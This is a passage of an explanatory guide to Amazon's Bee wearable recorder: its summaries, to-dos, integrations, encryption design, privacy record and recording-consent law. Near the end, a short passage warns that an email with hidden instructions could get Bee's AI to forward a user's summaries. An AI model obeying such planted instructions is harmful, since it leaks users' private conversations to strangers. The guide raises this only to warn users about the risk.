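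Bee also looks for patterns across many days, called insights. Amazon's examples include trends in the user's mood, changes in relationships and themes that recur over several weeks. Each insight has a title and a description, and Bee can attach suggested actions. In the developer documentation, the sample description is "You do your deepest work before 11am on days without early meetings", and the suggested action is to keep 9 to 11 a.m. free on Tuesdays and Thursdays.

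Detecting when a user does concentrated work sounds useful, but it is unclear how Bee would do it. Such work is mostly silent, so the microphones pick up little of it. Bee would have to infer the pattern from calendar gaps, emails or what the user says about their mornings, and it might not be able to distinguish a quiet morning of deep work from one spent reading the news.

The user's choice of what to record also skews the result. Someone who turns Bee on only for difficult meetings might get an insight about how stressed they sound, because Bee was off during their relaxed lunches. Users can dismiss an insight or mark it inaccurate, and Bee then leaves it out of the export.

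### Searching by keyword and by meaning

Bee's *Search* describes two ways to look through these records. The default is a keyword search that uses BM25, a standard formula for ranking text. A record ranks higher if it contains more of the words in the query, and rare words count for more than common ones. The formula also adjusts for length, because a long transcript would otherwise rank higher just for having more words.

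The other option is neural search. It usually converts the query and each stored text into a list of numbers, with similar lists for texts with similar meanings, and returns the texts whose lists are closest to the query's.

Suppose Maya searches for "When do we discuss spending?" Her conversation with Tom contains none of those words, so a keyword search would miss it unless Bee happened to use one in the summary. A neural search could find it because "spending" is close in meaning to "budget" and "discuss" to "go through". For a query such as "budget Thursday", a keyword search would work just as well and be faster. Bee advises trying keywords first and using neural search only if they fail.

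Keyword search covers conversations, daily memories and facts, while neural search covers only conversations. Neither covers to-dos or insights. One of Bee's sample queries for neural search is "What do you know about me?", although the stored facts, which neural search doesn't include, would answer it best. These limits apply to Bee's developer tools, and the search box in the app may combine the two methods.

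### A summary that reads well and is wrong

On Wednesday evening, Maya opens the app and reads this summary: "Tom has sent Maya the draft ahead of their budget review on Thursday at 10." The names, day, time and subject are correct, but Tom only promised to send the draft. Maya searches her inbox for an email that doesn't exist, when a correct summary would have prompted her to remind Tom.

A garbled word in a transcript often looks wrong, but nothing in this sentence would make Maya doubt it. The language model can make this mistake even when the transcript is perfect.

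AI systems that write medical notes make the same kind of mistake. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran 142 consultations through three commercial products that turn a doctor's conversation with a patient into notes. The consultations came from research collections and scenarios written for the study, and none involved a real patient. AI models searched the 565 resulting notes for errors. Two models then tried to refute each suspected error, and a third decided when they disagreed.

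About a third of the notes (31.3%) had at least one error that survived. Of the 618 surviving findings, which count some errors twice, 33.5% were wrong statements, 29.3% were additions and 23.1% were omissions. One note recorded a heart test as done when the patient still had to arrange it at reception, the same mistake as with Tom's draft. In another case, a clinician suggested a thumb splint and immediately changed it to a wrist brace, but the note recorded the thumb splint as applied.

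Fox and colleagues found errors in 28% to 97% of sampled notes, depending on how strict the reviewing standard was. The individual examples are firmer evidence than the overall rate, because a doctor among the authors reviewed 21 of the surviving findings and upheld 20, and an independent clinician upheld all 12 in a separate sample.

The study is most relevant to Bee's care-plan template. Two of the three products wrote up physical examinations after telephone consultations, in which the doctor couldn't have examined anyone. Headings may be part of the reason, since a language model can fill an empty section with something plausible, but Fox and colleagues didn't test that explanation. Anyone who uses Bee to record a relative's care should check that every medicine and test in the plan came up in the conversation.

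Medical notes have a specialised format, and some of their errors could come from poor audio. *DIAL-SUMMER* (Ramnath, Chitsazan and colleagues, 2026) avoided both problems by using 192 written chats between a person and an AI assistant. Meta's language model Llama 3.3 70B summarised each chat, and trained annotators compared the summaries with the originals. They found at least one invented or distorted statement in 70.3% of the summaries, and 29.7% skipped at least one whole turn of the chat. The skipped turns were mostly in the middle, while invented material tended to come at the end, where the model often added a closing comment of its own.

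The annotators were strict, and Llama 3.3 was already an old model when Frontier launched, so Bee may well do better. But the study also found that a speaker's claim appeared as fact in 20.8% of the summaries, a problem that a better model won't necessarily fix. If Tom tells Maya he has heard that the finance director is leaving, "The finance director is leaving" is a bad summary, even though every word came from Tom. Ramnath and colleagues consider this acceptable when little depends on it. But Bee could bring up the same sentence months later, when Maya has forgotten that it was a rumour.

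Extra context can reduce some errors. Researchers at Otter.ai, which sells a meeting note-taker, generated 2,126 artificial meetings with known right answers. *OSynth* (Porada, Tripathi and colleagues, 2026) used them to test systems built from OpenAI and Google models, first with the audio alone and then with emails, slides, earlier meetings and voice samples as well. The OpenAI system recovered 68% of the numbers from audio alone and 88% with everything. Google's improved only from 96% to 97.5%, because it had little room to improve. Accuracy in identifying who had taken on a task rose from 7% to 63% for Google's system and from 49% to 69% for OpenAI's.

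Bee has some of the same material if the user links email and a calendar and provides a voice sample, so it could benefit similarly. Otter.ai has a commercial interest in showing that context helps. Even with all the context, both systems assigned about a third of the tasks to the wrong person or to nobody. None of the three studies tested Bee.

### How a mistake becomes a fact

Suppose Bee swaps the speaker labels in Maya's conversation. The summary then has Maya promising to send the draft, and Bee might also store a pending fact such as "Maya prepares the budget drafts". Maya corrects the summary, but the fact is a separate record with its own number, and Bee's documentation doesn't mention summary edits changing facts from the same conversation. If the fact stays, Bee could still list the budget drafts when Maya asks in March what she is responsible for.

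By then the error would be hard to trace, because a fact in the export format has a creation time but no link to the conversation it came from. Maya could use the time to find the conversation, if she still has it. Confirming the fact without reading it carefully would make things worse, because the error would then be among the statements she had approved.

Users can edit a summary by long-pressing its text, and can edit or delete facts from the memory screen, according to Bee's tips for users. They can also delete a whole summary. The command-line tool lets users set a confirmed fact back to pending, which is useful when something was once true but may no longer be.

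It is safest to correct the summary and then check the memory screen for facts from the same day. Bee also suggests saying the main points aloud after a conversation. If Maya says "Tom will send me the draft before Thursday" while Bee is still recording, the transcript will have a second, clearer statement of Tom's promise, which makes a mistake less likely.

Bee's export tool downloads the full list of facts each time it runs, so a corrected fact replaces the old one at the next export. But if Maya deletes a conversation in the app, the exported copy on her computer stays until she deletes it or makes a complete new export into an empty folder. An AI assistant that reads the old folder would still find the wrong summary.

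## To-dos, calendars and connected apps

Maya and Tom's exchange should produce a task for Tom, who promised the draft, and an invitation to a budget review on Thursday at 10:00. Amazon advertises the same kind of help with errands, such as when a user says they will buy dish soap. Bee's documentation doesn't explain how the software finds such remarks. The software probably gives the transcript to a language model with instructions to look for tasks, but any method has to solve the same few problems.

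### From a remark to a task

The software has to recognise a commitment before it can act on it. "I'll send you the draft" is a commitment, but "I'd send you the draft if I had the figures" is not, and "I sent you the draft" describes a finished task. A language model can usually tell these sentences apart, but a search for the words "send" and "draft" would do so poorly.

An agreement can also take two people. Maya's "Let's go through the budget Thursday at ten" is only a proposal until Tom answers "Fine". If the speech recognition misses that half-second word, the only sign that he agreed is his offer of the draft.

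"I" refers to whoever is speaking, so the software needs the speaker label to work out whose task it is. Correct labels assign the draft to Tom, but if the labels are swapped, Maya gets a task to send Tom a draft that she doesn't have. The swap doesn't affect the invitation, since both of them will be at the meeting whoever proposed it. Both systems in Otter.ai's tests were weak at assigning tasks to the right person.

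Even if the labels are right, the to-do list belongs to Maya. Bee's developer pages show no field for a to-do's owner, so Bee apparently can't assign the draft to Tom the way project-management software would. It could add "Get the budget draft from Tom" to Maya's list, or leave the task out because it isn't hers. The company doesn't explain which it does. Adding the task would be more useful to Maya, because the meeting depends on Tom remembering. Either way, Tom gets no reminder unless someone sends him one.

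### What "Thursday at ten" leaves out

A calendar event needs a date, a start, an end and a time zone, and Maya's three words give only part of that. If the conversation took place in New York at 9 a.m. on Monday, December 7, 2026, the software has to count forward to Thursday, December 10, and assume that a budget review at ten is in the morning. It also needs Maya's location to set the time zone. In New York, 10 a.m. is 15:00 UTC in December but 14:00 UTC in July, because of daylight saving time.

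Each of these steps can go wrong. If the software took "ten" as 10:00 UTC, the meeting would appear in Maya's calendar at 5 a.m. If her phone had no signal until Friday and the software counted from the day the conversation arrived, it would book the meeting for December 17. "Next Thursday" is harder to interpret, because people who say it on a Monday don't all mean the same day. A linked calendar could help, for example if it shows that Maya is on holiday on one of the two dates.

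Nobody mentioned how long the review would last, so the software has to assume a length, perhaps half an hour or an hour. It also needs Tom's email address to invite him, and a name on a speaker label isn't enough, especially if Maya knows two Toms. Bee listed a connection to Google Contacts for the Pioneer, which would supply addresses, but neither Amazon's announcement nor Bee's current list of connections includes it. Bee might find the address in Maya's email instead.

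Tom said he would send the draft "before that", meaning before the meeting Maya had just proposed, so his deadline is Thursday at 10:00. A reminder at that time would be too late because the meeting would be starting, so Wednesday afternoon would be better. Bee's to-dos have a field for a reminder, which Bee calls an alarm, but the developer pages show no separate field for a deadline. It is unclear whether Bee proposes an alarm time itself or leaves that to the user.

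### Suggested and accepted to-dos

Bee keeps the tasks it proposes in a separate list of pending suggestions. Users can dismiss a suggestion or accept it, which makes it "a real todo", according to Bee's introduction to the command-line tool. They can also create to-dos themselves.

Suggested to-dos require Bee Pro, according to Bee's subscription FAQ. The FAQ doesn't mention any other kind of to-do, so people on the free plan can probably still enter their own.

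The table shows what Bee's developer pages list for an accepted to-do, with invented values for Maya.

| Field | Meaning | Maya's to-do |
|---|---|---|
| ID | A number that identifies the to-do | 10 |
| Text | The task in words | Get the budget draft from Tom |
| Completed | Whether the user has done it | No |
| Created | When it joined the list | Monday, December 7, 14:05 UTC |
| Alarm | When to remind the user (optional) | Wednesday, December 9, 20:00 UTC (3 p.m. in New York) |

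Bee accepts the alarm only as an exact time, such as "2026-12-09T20:00:00Z" (the Z stands for UTC), so "Wednesday afternoon" must first be converted to a specific time. Users can change or clear the alarm later.

Like a fact, a to-do has no listed link to the conversation it came from. If Maya found "Send Tom the budget draft" on her list two weeks later, she would have to search her conversations to learn why it was there.

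She can catch that error earlier, at the accept step. She knows on Monday that the draft is Tom's, so she would dismiss the suggestion. But then her list would have nothing about the draft, so it would be better to edit the text to "Get the budget draft from Tom." Someone who accepts a dozen suggestions at once in the evening may not notice the mistake.

A user who ignores suggestions could also miss a commitment. Bee's documentation doesn't list the fields for suggestions, so suggestions may not have alarms. If they don't, a promise that Bee correctly detected on Monday could stay in the pending list past Thursday without the user getting a reminder.

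A voice note has only one speaker, so there is no doubt about who is talking. After the conversation, Maya could record, "Check on Wednesday that Tom has sent the draft." According to Bee, the processed note can include the original text, a cleaned-up version, a reply from the assistant and a list of to-dos. The to-dos in Bee's example are plain text with no alarm field, so Maya may want to check that the reminder has a time.

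### What each connection does

Bee's home page listed six types of connection for Bee Pro subscribers in late November 2026: mail, calendar, Alexa, photos, Amazon.com and health. The table combines that list with details from Amazon's announcement and Bee's developer pages.

| Connection | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Gmail | The user's email | Suggested follow-ups, a summary of the day's email, drafts |
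| Google Calendar | The user's events | A daily brief, a calendar section in the daily memory, invitations |
| Microsoft Outlook | Not specified, though Outlook has both email and a calendar | Drafts or invitations, probably as with Google's services |
| Alexa+ | A spoken question, plus Bee's summaries, insights and to-dos | A spoken answer |
| Amazon.com | Things the user mentions | Product recommendations |
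| Apple HealthKit | Health data from the iPhone | Insights that combine health with the rest of the user's day |
| Photos | Pictures from the phone's gallery | Pictures to go with the daily memory |

Bee has connected to Gmail and Google Calendar since the Pioneer, whose sales page doesn't mention Outlook. Outlook support makes Bee useful to many more office workers, though some will first need their employer's permission because companies can block outside apps from work accounts.

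Bee can draft an email based on something Maya said aloud, and it can also suggest a follow-up based on something in her inbox. Linking her email account therefore gives Bee information from people it hasn't recorded. For example, if Tom emails to ask for last year's figures, Bee could suggest a reply.

### Drafting emails and invitations

The feature that writes emails and invitations began on the Pioneer under the name Actions. Amazon introduced it in its January 2026 update, written by Bee co-founder Maria Zollo. GeekWire reported that Actions was among four major features Bee had shipped in 90 days. Engadget's *Bee has been busy since its acquisition by Amazon last year* pointed out that the existing Pioneer could run all four.

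Frontier and Eclipse therefore add nothing essential to Actions. The microphone only captures the conversation, while the cloud service writes the draft and the linked account stores it. Early Pioneer buyers should even have an advantage, because Bee lets them keep existing features for free, and those presumably include Actions.

For Maya, the feature could produce a short email to Tom: "Looking forward to going through the budget on Thursday at 10. Please send me the draft before then." The email is the most practical way to get the task to Tom, since she can't send it to him from her to-do list. The invitation would put the meeting in both calendars.

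### Approval before sending

Amazon hasn't made clear whether the user has to approve an email or invitation before it goes out. Its launch announcement says that Bee can "draft follow-up emails, or create calendar invites" and doesn't mention an approval step. The word "draft" suggests that the user sends the email. But according to the January update, Bee can draft the email, create the invite "and handle it for you". Zollo told Bloomberg, in the interview that The Star carried, that "we can take actions on your behalf" directly from the app.

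For emails, the user probably opens a suggestion and taps a button, which fits the phrase "directly from the app." How invitations work is less certain. An event only in Maya's calendar affects nobody else, and she can delete it if the time is wrong, but if Tom is added as a guest, he may get an email about it. Google Calendar lets software choose whether to notify guests, so "create" could mean creating the event with or without notifying him.

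Approval matters because a mistake is easier to fix in Maya's app than after it reaches Tom. If the speaker labels were swapped, Bee might write, "I'll send you the draft before Thursday." If that message went out automatically, Tom could reasonably think Maya had taken over his task, and neither would bring a draft to the meeting.

The permissions a user grants when linking Gmail may not show whether Bee only drafts email or also sends it. One Google permission covers both managing drafts and sending email, so an app that only writes drafts may still ask for the right to send. A safer check is to have a short conversation with a friend who knows about the test, agree to a meeting and an email, and then look in the Sent folder and ask whether the friend received anything.

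### Alexa+ and Amazon.com

Bee's Alexa integration arrived with the new devices, nine months after GeekWire wrote in January that Amazon had declined to discuss any such plans. Rao reports that the integration works through compatible Echo devices, Amazon's smart speakers. Bee's sample questions are "What are my Bee insights from yesterday?" and "What are my Bee to-dos?", and Amazon's examples include asking for the name of a book that a friend recommended.

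In that last example, the book's title might not appear in a summary or a to-do. Alexa would then need to search the conversation itself, but Amazon describes access only to summaries, insights and to-dos. Alexa can probably answer if the summary kept the title, but may not be able to if it shortened "She recommended *Middlemarch*" to "They talked about books".

Amazon describes Alexa reading from Bee but not writing to it. Alexa has its own to-do list, which is probably why the sample question includes the word "Bee". If the two lists don't merge, Maya would have to remember which one holds the reminder about Tom's draft. She would also have to be comfortable with a speaker reading her to-dos aloud in a shared kitchen.

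Product recommendations from the Amazon.com connection appear in Bee's mobile and desktop apps and on the Amazon homepage. In the dish soap example, the user mentions in conversation that they need to buy dish soap, and later sees it when they open Amazon. The announcement describes only recommendations and doesn't mention Bee placing an order.

Mentioning a product is weaker evidence of intent than promising to send a draft. If Tom complains that his espresso machine has broken, Amazon might show Maya espresso machines she has no reason to buy. The television dialogue that Magid found in his transcripts could have the same effect. If a family shares one Amazon account, a conversation about a birthday present could put the present on the homepage for everyone to see. Unlike the to-dos, these recommendations have an obvious commercial benefit for Amazon, whether or not they help the user remember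 anything.

### Health data and photos

An iPhone can count steps for HealthKit by itself, but heart rate and detailed sleep data usually come from a watch or another sensor. According to the January update, Bee combines health data with conversations, emails and calendar entries to look for patterns. It might find that Maya sleeps less before budget meetings. If she has one such meeting a month, establishing that pattern would take most of a year, and she might have slept badly for other reasons.

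HealthKit is available only on Apple devices. Bee's home page calls the connection "Health", which could include an Android equivalent, but Amazon's announcement mentions only HealthKit.

A photo of a whiteboard can make the daily memory of a meeting more useful, and Bee says it can also add context to photos based on places and moments. For example, a three-year-old photo of a restaurant table could carry a note of who was there and what they talked about. The command-line tool can list a user's photos by day and download them one at a time, so linking the gallery seems to copy the pictures themselves to Bee's service rather than only read their dates and places.

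### The desktop app

The desktop app shows summaries and transcripts of the same conversations as the phone app. It is mainly useful for office work, because copying a summary into a document or an email is easier on a computer.

Amazon presents the app as a place to read the text Bee generates. It is unclear whether the app can also record a video call's audio directly from the computer, which would get around the problem of calls taken through earbuds.

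### Common apps that are missing

Bee's list of integrations in late November did not include Slack, Microsoft Teams, Zoom, Notion or any task manager such as Todoist, Asana or Apple Reminders. The list may grow, since Bee promises more integrations without naming them, and Amazon uses the word "including" before Gmail, Google Calendar and Outlook.

For many people, task managers are the biggest gap. Someone who plans their week in Todoist would have to copy each to-do over by hand or keep two lists. Email is a partial workaround because some task managers turn forwarded messages into tasks, so a user could address Bee's draft email to their task manager.

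### Tools for developers and other AI assistants

People who can use a command line have more options. They turn on Developer Mode by tapping the version number in the Bee app's settings five times, then install Bee's free tool on a computer. Bee's getting-started guide lists the iPhone app as a requirement, but the introduction to the tool mentions only the latest version of the app, so Android owners may have to test whether it works for them.

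The tool exports all of a user's to-dos to one text file, divided into open and completed, and puts conversations and daily memories into folders by date. Any text editor can open and search these files. A user on the free plan might want to export summaries before the 14-day limit, if Bee allows the tool on that plan.

Bee also sends live updates when a to-do appears, changes or disappears, and the tool can forward each one to a web address. A developer could use this to post every new to-do to a Slack channel, an integration Bee lacks. Bee doesn't guarantee delivery, so a reliable version would also compare its list with a full export from time to time. The documented events don't include new suggestions, so the program would have to fetch those separately.

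The tool's simplest use for most people is probably connecting Bee to another AI assistant. It supports the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for giving AI assistants access to outside data and functions. One command links Bee to Anthropic's Claude or Claude Code, or to OpenAI's Codex. These assistants normally run on their companies' servers, so the text they read leaves the user's computer, although Bee writes that the data stay there.

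Bee's *MCP* lists 34 functions that an assistant can use, eight of them for to-dos. The assistant can both read and accept suggested to-dos, so a person doesn't always approve them. An assistant that accepted every suggestion would fill Maya's list with tasks she had never looked at, including any that belonged to Tom. Other functions return the user's photos, frequent places and current location.

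Bee also offers a Skill, a ready-made package of instructions for AI agents. Users can give an agent one of Bee's sample prompts to find anything they said they would do but never turned into a to-do, and to suggest times for it. This could recover promises that Bee missed and suggestions that users never accepted. They can use another sample prompt to request a weekly update email covering finished work, obstacles and plans.

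None of the 34 functions sends an email or creates a calendar event. An assistant can use Bee to read the day's emails and events and draft Maya's message to Tom, but it would need its own Gmail connection to send the message.

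## What happens to the audio and the data

Amazon promises that Bee deletes the audio of each conversation, but Bee keeps the text. Amazon also says it can't read that text, a claim that depends on a fairly complicated encryption system.

### Deleted audio and stored text

Amazon's promise not to keep audio covers every Bee device. Amazon writes in its launch announcement that audio "is never stored, cannot be accessed or shared", and elsewhere that Bee processes audio and then deletes it. Taken literally, these statements conflict, because software has to hold sound for at least a moment to transcribe it. Amazon presumably means that Bee keeps no audio once it has the text. It gives no time limit for deletion, which matters mostly for conversations that have to wait for a phone signal.

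When Amazon agreed to buy Bee, its spokesperson did not commit to the startup's policy of not storing audio, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). Amazon has since committed to it twice, in January and October 2026.

Neither statement applies to text. In the January update, Amazon wrote that customers can delete their transcripts, summaries and other personal data, which implies that Bee otherwise keeps them. Bee calls the free plan's 14-day limit a "storage" limit, which suggests that it erases older conversations rather than hiding them, but it doesn't confirm this. It is also unclear whether Bee erases the facts it drew from those conversations. A Pro subscriber who never deletes anything will build up a record covering years.

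Amazon wrote in January that, since the acquisition, nobody but the customer can access transcripts and summaries, "not even Amazon or Bee", unless the customer shares them. On its home page, Bee applies this claim more broadly to "your data" and adds that only the user controls the encryption.

Amazon's claim goes well beyond ordinary encryption. BGR's *Amazon's AI 'Bee' Gadget Sounds Like A Privacy Nightmare* describes Bee's data as encrypted at rest and in transit, which means while it is stored on a disk and while it is being sent there. This protects the data from a thief who steals the disk or taps the connection, but not from the company that holds the key, the long secret number that turns scrambled data back into readable text. For Amazon's claim to be true, its employees must not be able to get the key.

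### Why Bee's servers need the key

Korshakov, one of Bee's founding engineers, gave the best explanation of how Bee attempts this in a talk roughly eight months after the acquisition, before the new devices came out. He didn't use the name Bee Private Compute, but that is almost certainly Amazon's name for the system he described. He said Bee would publish the details later, but it doesn't appear to have done so.

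The user's phone holds the only permanent copy of the key, and users can't turn the encryption off. The phone temporarily shares the key with Bee's servers so that language models there can read and summarise the text. Without it, the servers could do little more than store encrypted text. Bee could avoid sharing the key by running the models on the phone, but it has said that those models aren't ready, and Korshakov doesn't want the work to drain the user's battery. He also wants Bee to carry out tasks that last for days, even while the phone is offline.

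In its instructions for AI agents, Bee calls all its data "end-to-end encrypted". In a messaging app such as Signal, that term means only the sender's and recipient's devices can read a message, and the company's servers never have the decryption key. Bee's servers hold the key for days at a time, so Bee uses the term loosely.

### How the phone checks the server

Before Maya's phone sends the key, it checks that the server is running Bee's real software and not a version altered to copy her conversations. This check is called attestation. Korshakov considered Bee's procedure too complicated for the talk, but attestation generally works as follows. As the server starts, trusted hardware calculates a fingerprint of the server's software, a short code that changes if anyone alters even one character of the program. The hardware signs the fingerprint, and the phone checks the signature and compares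 the fingerprint with the approved one.

The phone also checks that the software appears in a public log. Bee uses Sigstore, a set of open tools for signing software and recording the signatures where anyone can look them up. If an Amazon employee wrote a special version that saved Maya's transcripts, her phone would not send the key unless that version was in the log, where anyone could find it.

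An impostor could still try to pass along a real server's attestation and collect the key. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, describes a defence for its servers in *Amazon EC2 instance attestation*. The attestation includes a public encryption key, and only the server that holds the matching private key can read the reply. Korshakov said Bee runs on ordinary AWS servers, but did not say whether it uses this feature. Bee puts the attestation and the proof from the log in the server's certificate, the file that identifies the server when the phone connects. This should have much the same effect.

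Bee issues those certificates itself instead of getting them from a public authority. This is one of the few details outsiders can confirm, because Bee tells developers they must set their programs to trust its private certificates.

### Where the key goes and when it expires

Once the checks succeed, the phone sends the key to one of Bee's main servers, which copies it to similar servers in the protected environment. The servers use confidential computing, in which hardware shields a running program's memory from the people who operate the machine.

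The servers can then decrypt Maya's transcript and pass it to a language model. Bee runs the models itself because sending the text to another AI company would take it outside the protected environment. This appears to have changed since January 2025, when Bee said it was using models from OpenAI and Google. Bee now promises "top AI models" in Bee Pro but doesn't name them. Many leading models are available only through their makers or a few large cloud companies, so it would be useful to know which ones Bee means and where they run.

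The table shows who has what under Korshakov's design.

| | Has the key | Has readable text |
|---|---|---|
| Maya's phone | Yes, permanently | Yes |
| Bee's main servers | Yes, in memory for up to seven days | Yes, while working |
| Servers that run the language models | No | Only the text they are processing |
| Amazon and Bee employees | No | No |

Keeping the key off the language-model servers limits the damage if someone breaks into one. The intruder might see the conversation the model is summarising at that moment, but couldn't unlock years of older ones.

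The main servers erase the key from memory after seven days. Korshakov said that 24 hours would be too short because someone might not open their phone for a day. This suggests that the phone renews the loan whenever it connects. If Maya last opened the app on Monday, December 7, the servers would erase her key on December 14. Her encrypted data would remain, but Bee couldn't read it until her phone reconnected.

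The seven-day limit therefore changes little for someone who opens the app every day, because Bee's servers nearly always have a current key. It mainly protects people who stop using Bee. Korshakov didn't address what happens under this limit if Maya loses her phone. Unless the key is backed up, such as in her Apple or Google account, she could lose her whole archive.

### What the checks can't prove

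Attestation identifies the software on a server, but it can't show that the software is free of faults. A program could pass every check and still have a bug that writes conversations to an unprotected file. Korshakov acknowledged that the software has bugs. Bee tries to limit the risk by writing as little new code as possible. The new code is about 20,000 lines, mostly for checking attestations, in a language designed to prevent common memory errors. Auditors can read that much code closely, but the system also relies on a lot of existing software.

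The public log has a similar limit. Anyone can see that Bee has put a new version into use, but a fingerprint doesn't reveal what the version does, so someone has to examine the software itself to find out. Bee can give auditors every version it has ever used, and Korshakov said it works with outside audit firms "all the time". But it doesn't make the full audit material public, so customers have to trust that the audits happened and went well.

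They also have to trust Amazon more than the phrase "not even Amazon" suggests. The team that writes Bee's software can't change the log, which a separate Amazon team controls, and changes need approval from senior employees. Korshakov called getting around this "virtually impossible." The arrangement protects strongly against one dishonest engineer, but less against a decision by the company, because both teams work for Amazon.

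The Bee app is probably the most important gap. It stores the key and determines whether a server has passed the checks, and Amazon writes and updates it. Korshakov described a public log for the server software but didn't mention one for the app. If an update skipped the checks, most users couldn't tell.

The hardware signature has the same problem if it comes from AWS, because Amazon would then be vouching for its own servers. Some chipmakers, such as AMD, sign attestations with their own keys, which would involve a company other than Amazon. It is unclear which kind of signature Bee uses.

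Even with these gaps, the design protects data much better than a written promise would. An employee who wanted to read Maya's transcripts would have to defeat several technical barriers and would probably leave evidence, while on an ordinary cloud service they might need only the right password.

### Amazon's record with Echo and Ring

Critics of the acquisition doubted Amazon's privacy promises because of its earlier devices. Mozilla's *Amazon Echo Hub* points to a 2023 case in which the US Federal Trade Commission accused Amazon of keeping children's Alexa voice recordings for years and undermining parents' requests to delete them. Amazon agreed to pay $25 million. SiliconANGLE cited Ring, Amazon's home camera business, which had given footage to the police without the owners' consent. Amazon told Senator Edward Markey in 2022 that it had done this 11 times that year, in emergencies involving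 a risk of death or serious injury.

The Federal Trade Commission also accused Ring in 2023 of letting employees and contractors watch customers' private videos. Ring agreed to pay $5.8 million.

Amazon responded in July 2025 that it had been a "strong steward of customer data" since its founding and had never been in the business of selling personal information. The complaints were about keeping data too long and letting the wrong people see it, not about selling it.

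Bee Private Compute addresses the Ring cases better than the Alexa case, because its purpose is to stop employees from seeing customers' data at all. The Alexa case was about whether Amazon deleted what it had agreed to delete, and Bee users can't check that either. Auditors could confirm that the server software discards audio, but Amazon hasn't published an auditor's report.

### The privacy notice

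Bee had its own privacy notice in 2025. The privacy page on its website now shows Amazon's *Privacy Notice* (2026), which applies to everything from physical stores to Alexa and has no section on Bee. Under this notice, Amazon can use personal information to recommend products, choose advertisements and develop generative AI models. It can also release information to comply with the law.

This looks like a step back from July 2025, when Bee had pledged not to sell data or train models on it, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Amazon acquires a wearable company whose product is always listening*. Amazon writes that data it acquires with a business stays subject to the promises in the earlier privacy notice unless the customer agrees otherwise. That may still protect people who owned a Pioneer before the acquisition, but people who buy a Frontier or Eclipse can't rely on it.

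The encryption makes the broad notice less worrying. If Amazon can't read Maya's transcripts, it can't train a model on them or use them to choose advertisements, even if the notice allows it. The notice matters more for information outside the encryption, such as her account details, records of when she uses the device, and anything she shares with another Amazon service. A clear statement from Amazon that it doesn't train models on Bee conversations would still be useful, because the company could change the design.

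Encryption also wouldn't stop a court from ordering Maya herself to hand over a transcript. Conversations that people would once have half forgotten could become written evidence in a divorce or an employment dispute.

### What changes when a user links another service

Amazon promises that it can't read a user's data "unless you choose to share it". Linking Bee to another Amazon service probably counts as choosing to share it.

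If Maya asks an Echo speaker for her Bee to-dos, Alexa has to receive the list in readable form to read it aloud. Amazon's *Alexa Terms of Use* cover her question, so Bee's promise about deleting audio doesn't apply to it. Under those terms, Alexa records what users say to it, sends the audio to the cloud and retains the interaction. The terms advise people not to share sensitive information with Alexa if they don't want Amazon to use it.

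Users can delete their Alexa recordings and transcripts, or have Amazon delete them automatically, according to Amazon's *Alexa, Echo Devices, and Your Privacy*. Maya should assume that she has to do this separately from deleting data in the Bee app. If she deletes the conversation with Tom in the app, Alexa may still have a record of telling her about his draft.

Bishop (2026) reports in *Amazon's new AI devices can listen to conversations* that the shopping connection works only for users who opt in. To put dish soap on Maya's Amazon homepage, Bee has to send Amazon.com some information about what she said. Amazon hasn't explained whether Bee sends only the words "dish soap" or also the sentence around them. Even a product name can be revealing if the product is a pregnancy test. Amazon also hasn't made clear whether these mentions can affect the ads she sees elsewhere.

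Most of the information moves from Gmail or Outlook into Bee. Google or Microsoft holds anything that Bee writes back, such as a draft email, and Bee's encryption doesn't cover it. Bee's encryption also doesn't cover copies that users make with its *Your AI, your memory* tools, which export conversations to ordinary files or connect them to outside AI assistants.

Linking email also lets strangers put text in front of Bee's AI. Someone could send Maya a message with hidden instructions to forward her recent summaries. Encryption wouldn't prevent this, because the AI has legitimate access to both the email and the summaries. When an audience member asked about AI agents that do damage, Korshakov replied that only sandboxing had worked in his experiments, which means running the agent in a closed space where it can't do harm. He also wants something between the agent and any change it tries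 to make outside that space. He didn't describe what that would be in Bee's case, so users who link their email have a good reason to read every draft before sending it.

### The people being recorded

Tom hasn't bought a Bee or agreed to any terms, but the budget conversation includes his words too. Bee warns in its instructions for AI agents that transcripts can include "private conversations never intended to be recorded or shared".

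Amazon's main safeguard for people like Tom is a prompt that, according to the announcement, asks users to get permission from "call participants" each time they start a recording. This wording covers calls but not the face-to-face conversations that Frontier mostly picks up.

Jeff Williams, a former AWS security engineer who is now chief information security officer at Sigma360, raised a more basic objection the day after the launch. He told Bishop (2026), in *Amazon's new Bee AI devices have a bystander problem*, that the prompt and the indicator light reach the wearer, not the people being recorded. Amazon pointed to safeguards including the automatic shutoff and the reminders to ask permission. Williams has the better argument, because both safeguards still depend on the wearer.

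A prompt at the start of a recording also works better for a phone call than for a day of wearing Frontier. If Maya turns it on at 8 a.m. and talks to six people before lunch, without a silence long enough to trigger the shutoff, she sees only one prompt, before she talks to any of them. Bee can't verify that she asks all six for permission or that they agree.

The light helps only people who notice it and know what it means, and most people will take the device for a fitness band. ConsumerAffairs wrote in 2025 that the Pioneer's light glowed red when the microphone was muted and stayed off during recording, but Bee's later help pages describe a green light during recording. Someone who remembered the old system would think an unlit device was listening.

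### What the law requires

Under US federal law (18 U.S.C. § 2511), recording a conversation requires the consent of only one party, who can be the person recording, unless the purpose is to commit a crime or a civil wrong such as fraud. New York has a similar rule, so Maya can legally record the budget conversation there without telling Tom.

The federal rule stops protecting Maya if she isn't part of the conversation. Suppose she leaves her phone on the meeting-room table, with an Eclipse running on the back, and goes to get coffee. If Tom and a colleague then talk privately, neither has consented and Maya is no longer a party. Deleting the audio probably wouldn't help her, because the federal definition of interception covers acquiring the contents of a conversation with a device, even if nobody keeps the audio.

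California has a stricter law. Section 632 of its Penal Code requires consent from everyone in a confidential conversation, where someone could reasonably expect that nobody is listening in or recording. A budget discussion behind a closed office door would normally qualify, but a loud exchange in a crowded café might not. A first offence can bring a fine of up to $2,500 per violation and up to a year in jail. The person recorded can also sue for $5,000 per violation or three times the actual damages, whichever is greater.

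The rule for calls involving a mobile phone is stricter still, which matters for Eclipse. Section 632.7 requires everyone's consent to record them, even if nothing said is confidential. In Amazon's example of relatives planning a holiday, every relative on the line would have to consent. Live transcription without stored audio is less certain to count as "recording" under these sections, but users would be unwise to assume it doesn't.

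The stricter rule can also apply to calls across state lines. In *Kearney v. Salomon Smith Barney* (2006), the California Supreme Court applied California law to calls that a brokerage's Atlanta office had recorded with clients in California. The court noted that a business can comply by telling everyone at the start of the call that it is recording. Maya could do the same by saying, "I'm using an AI device that keeps a transcript of this, is that all right?"

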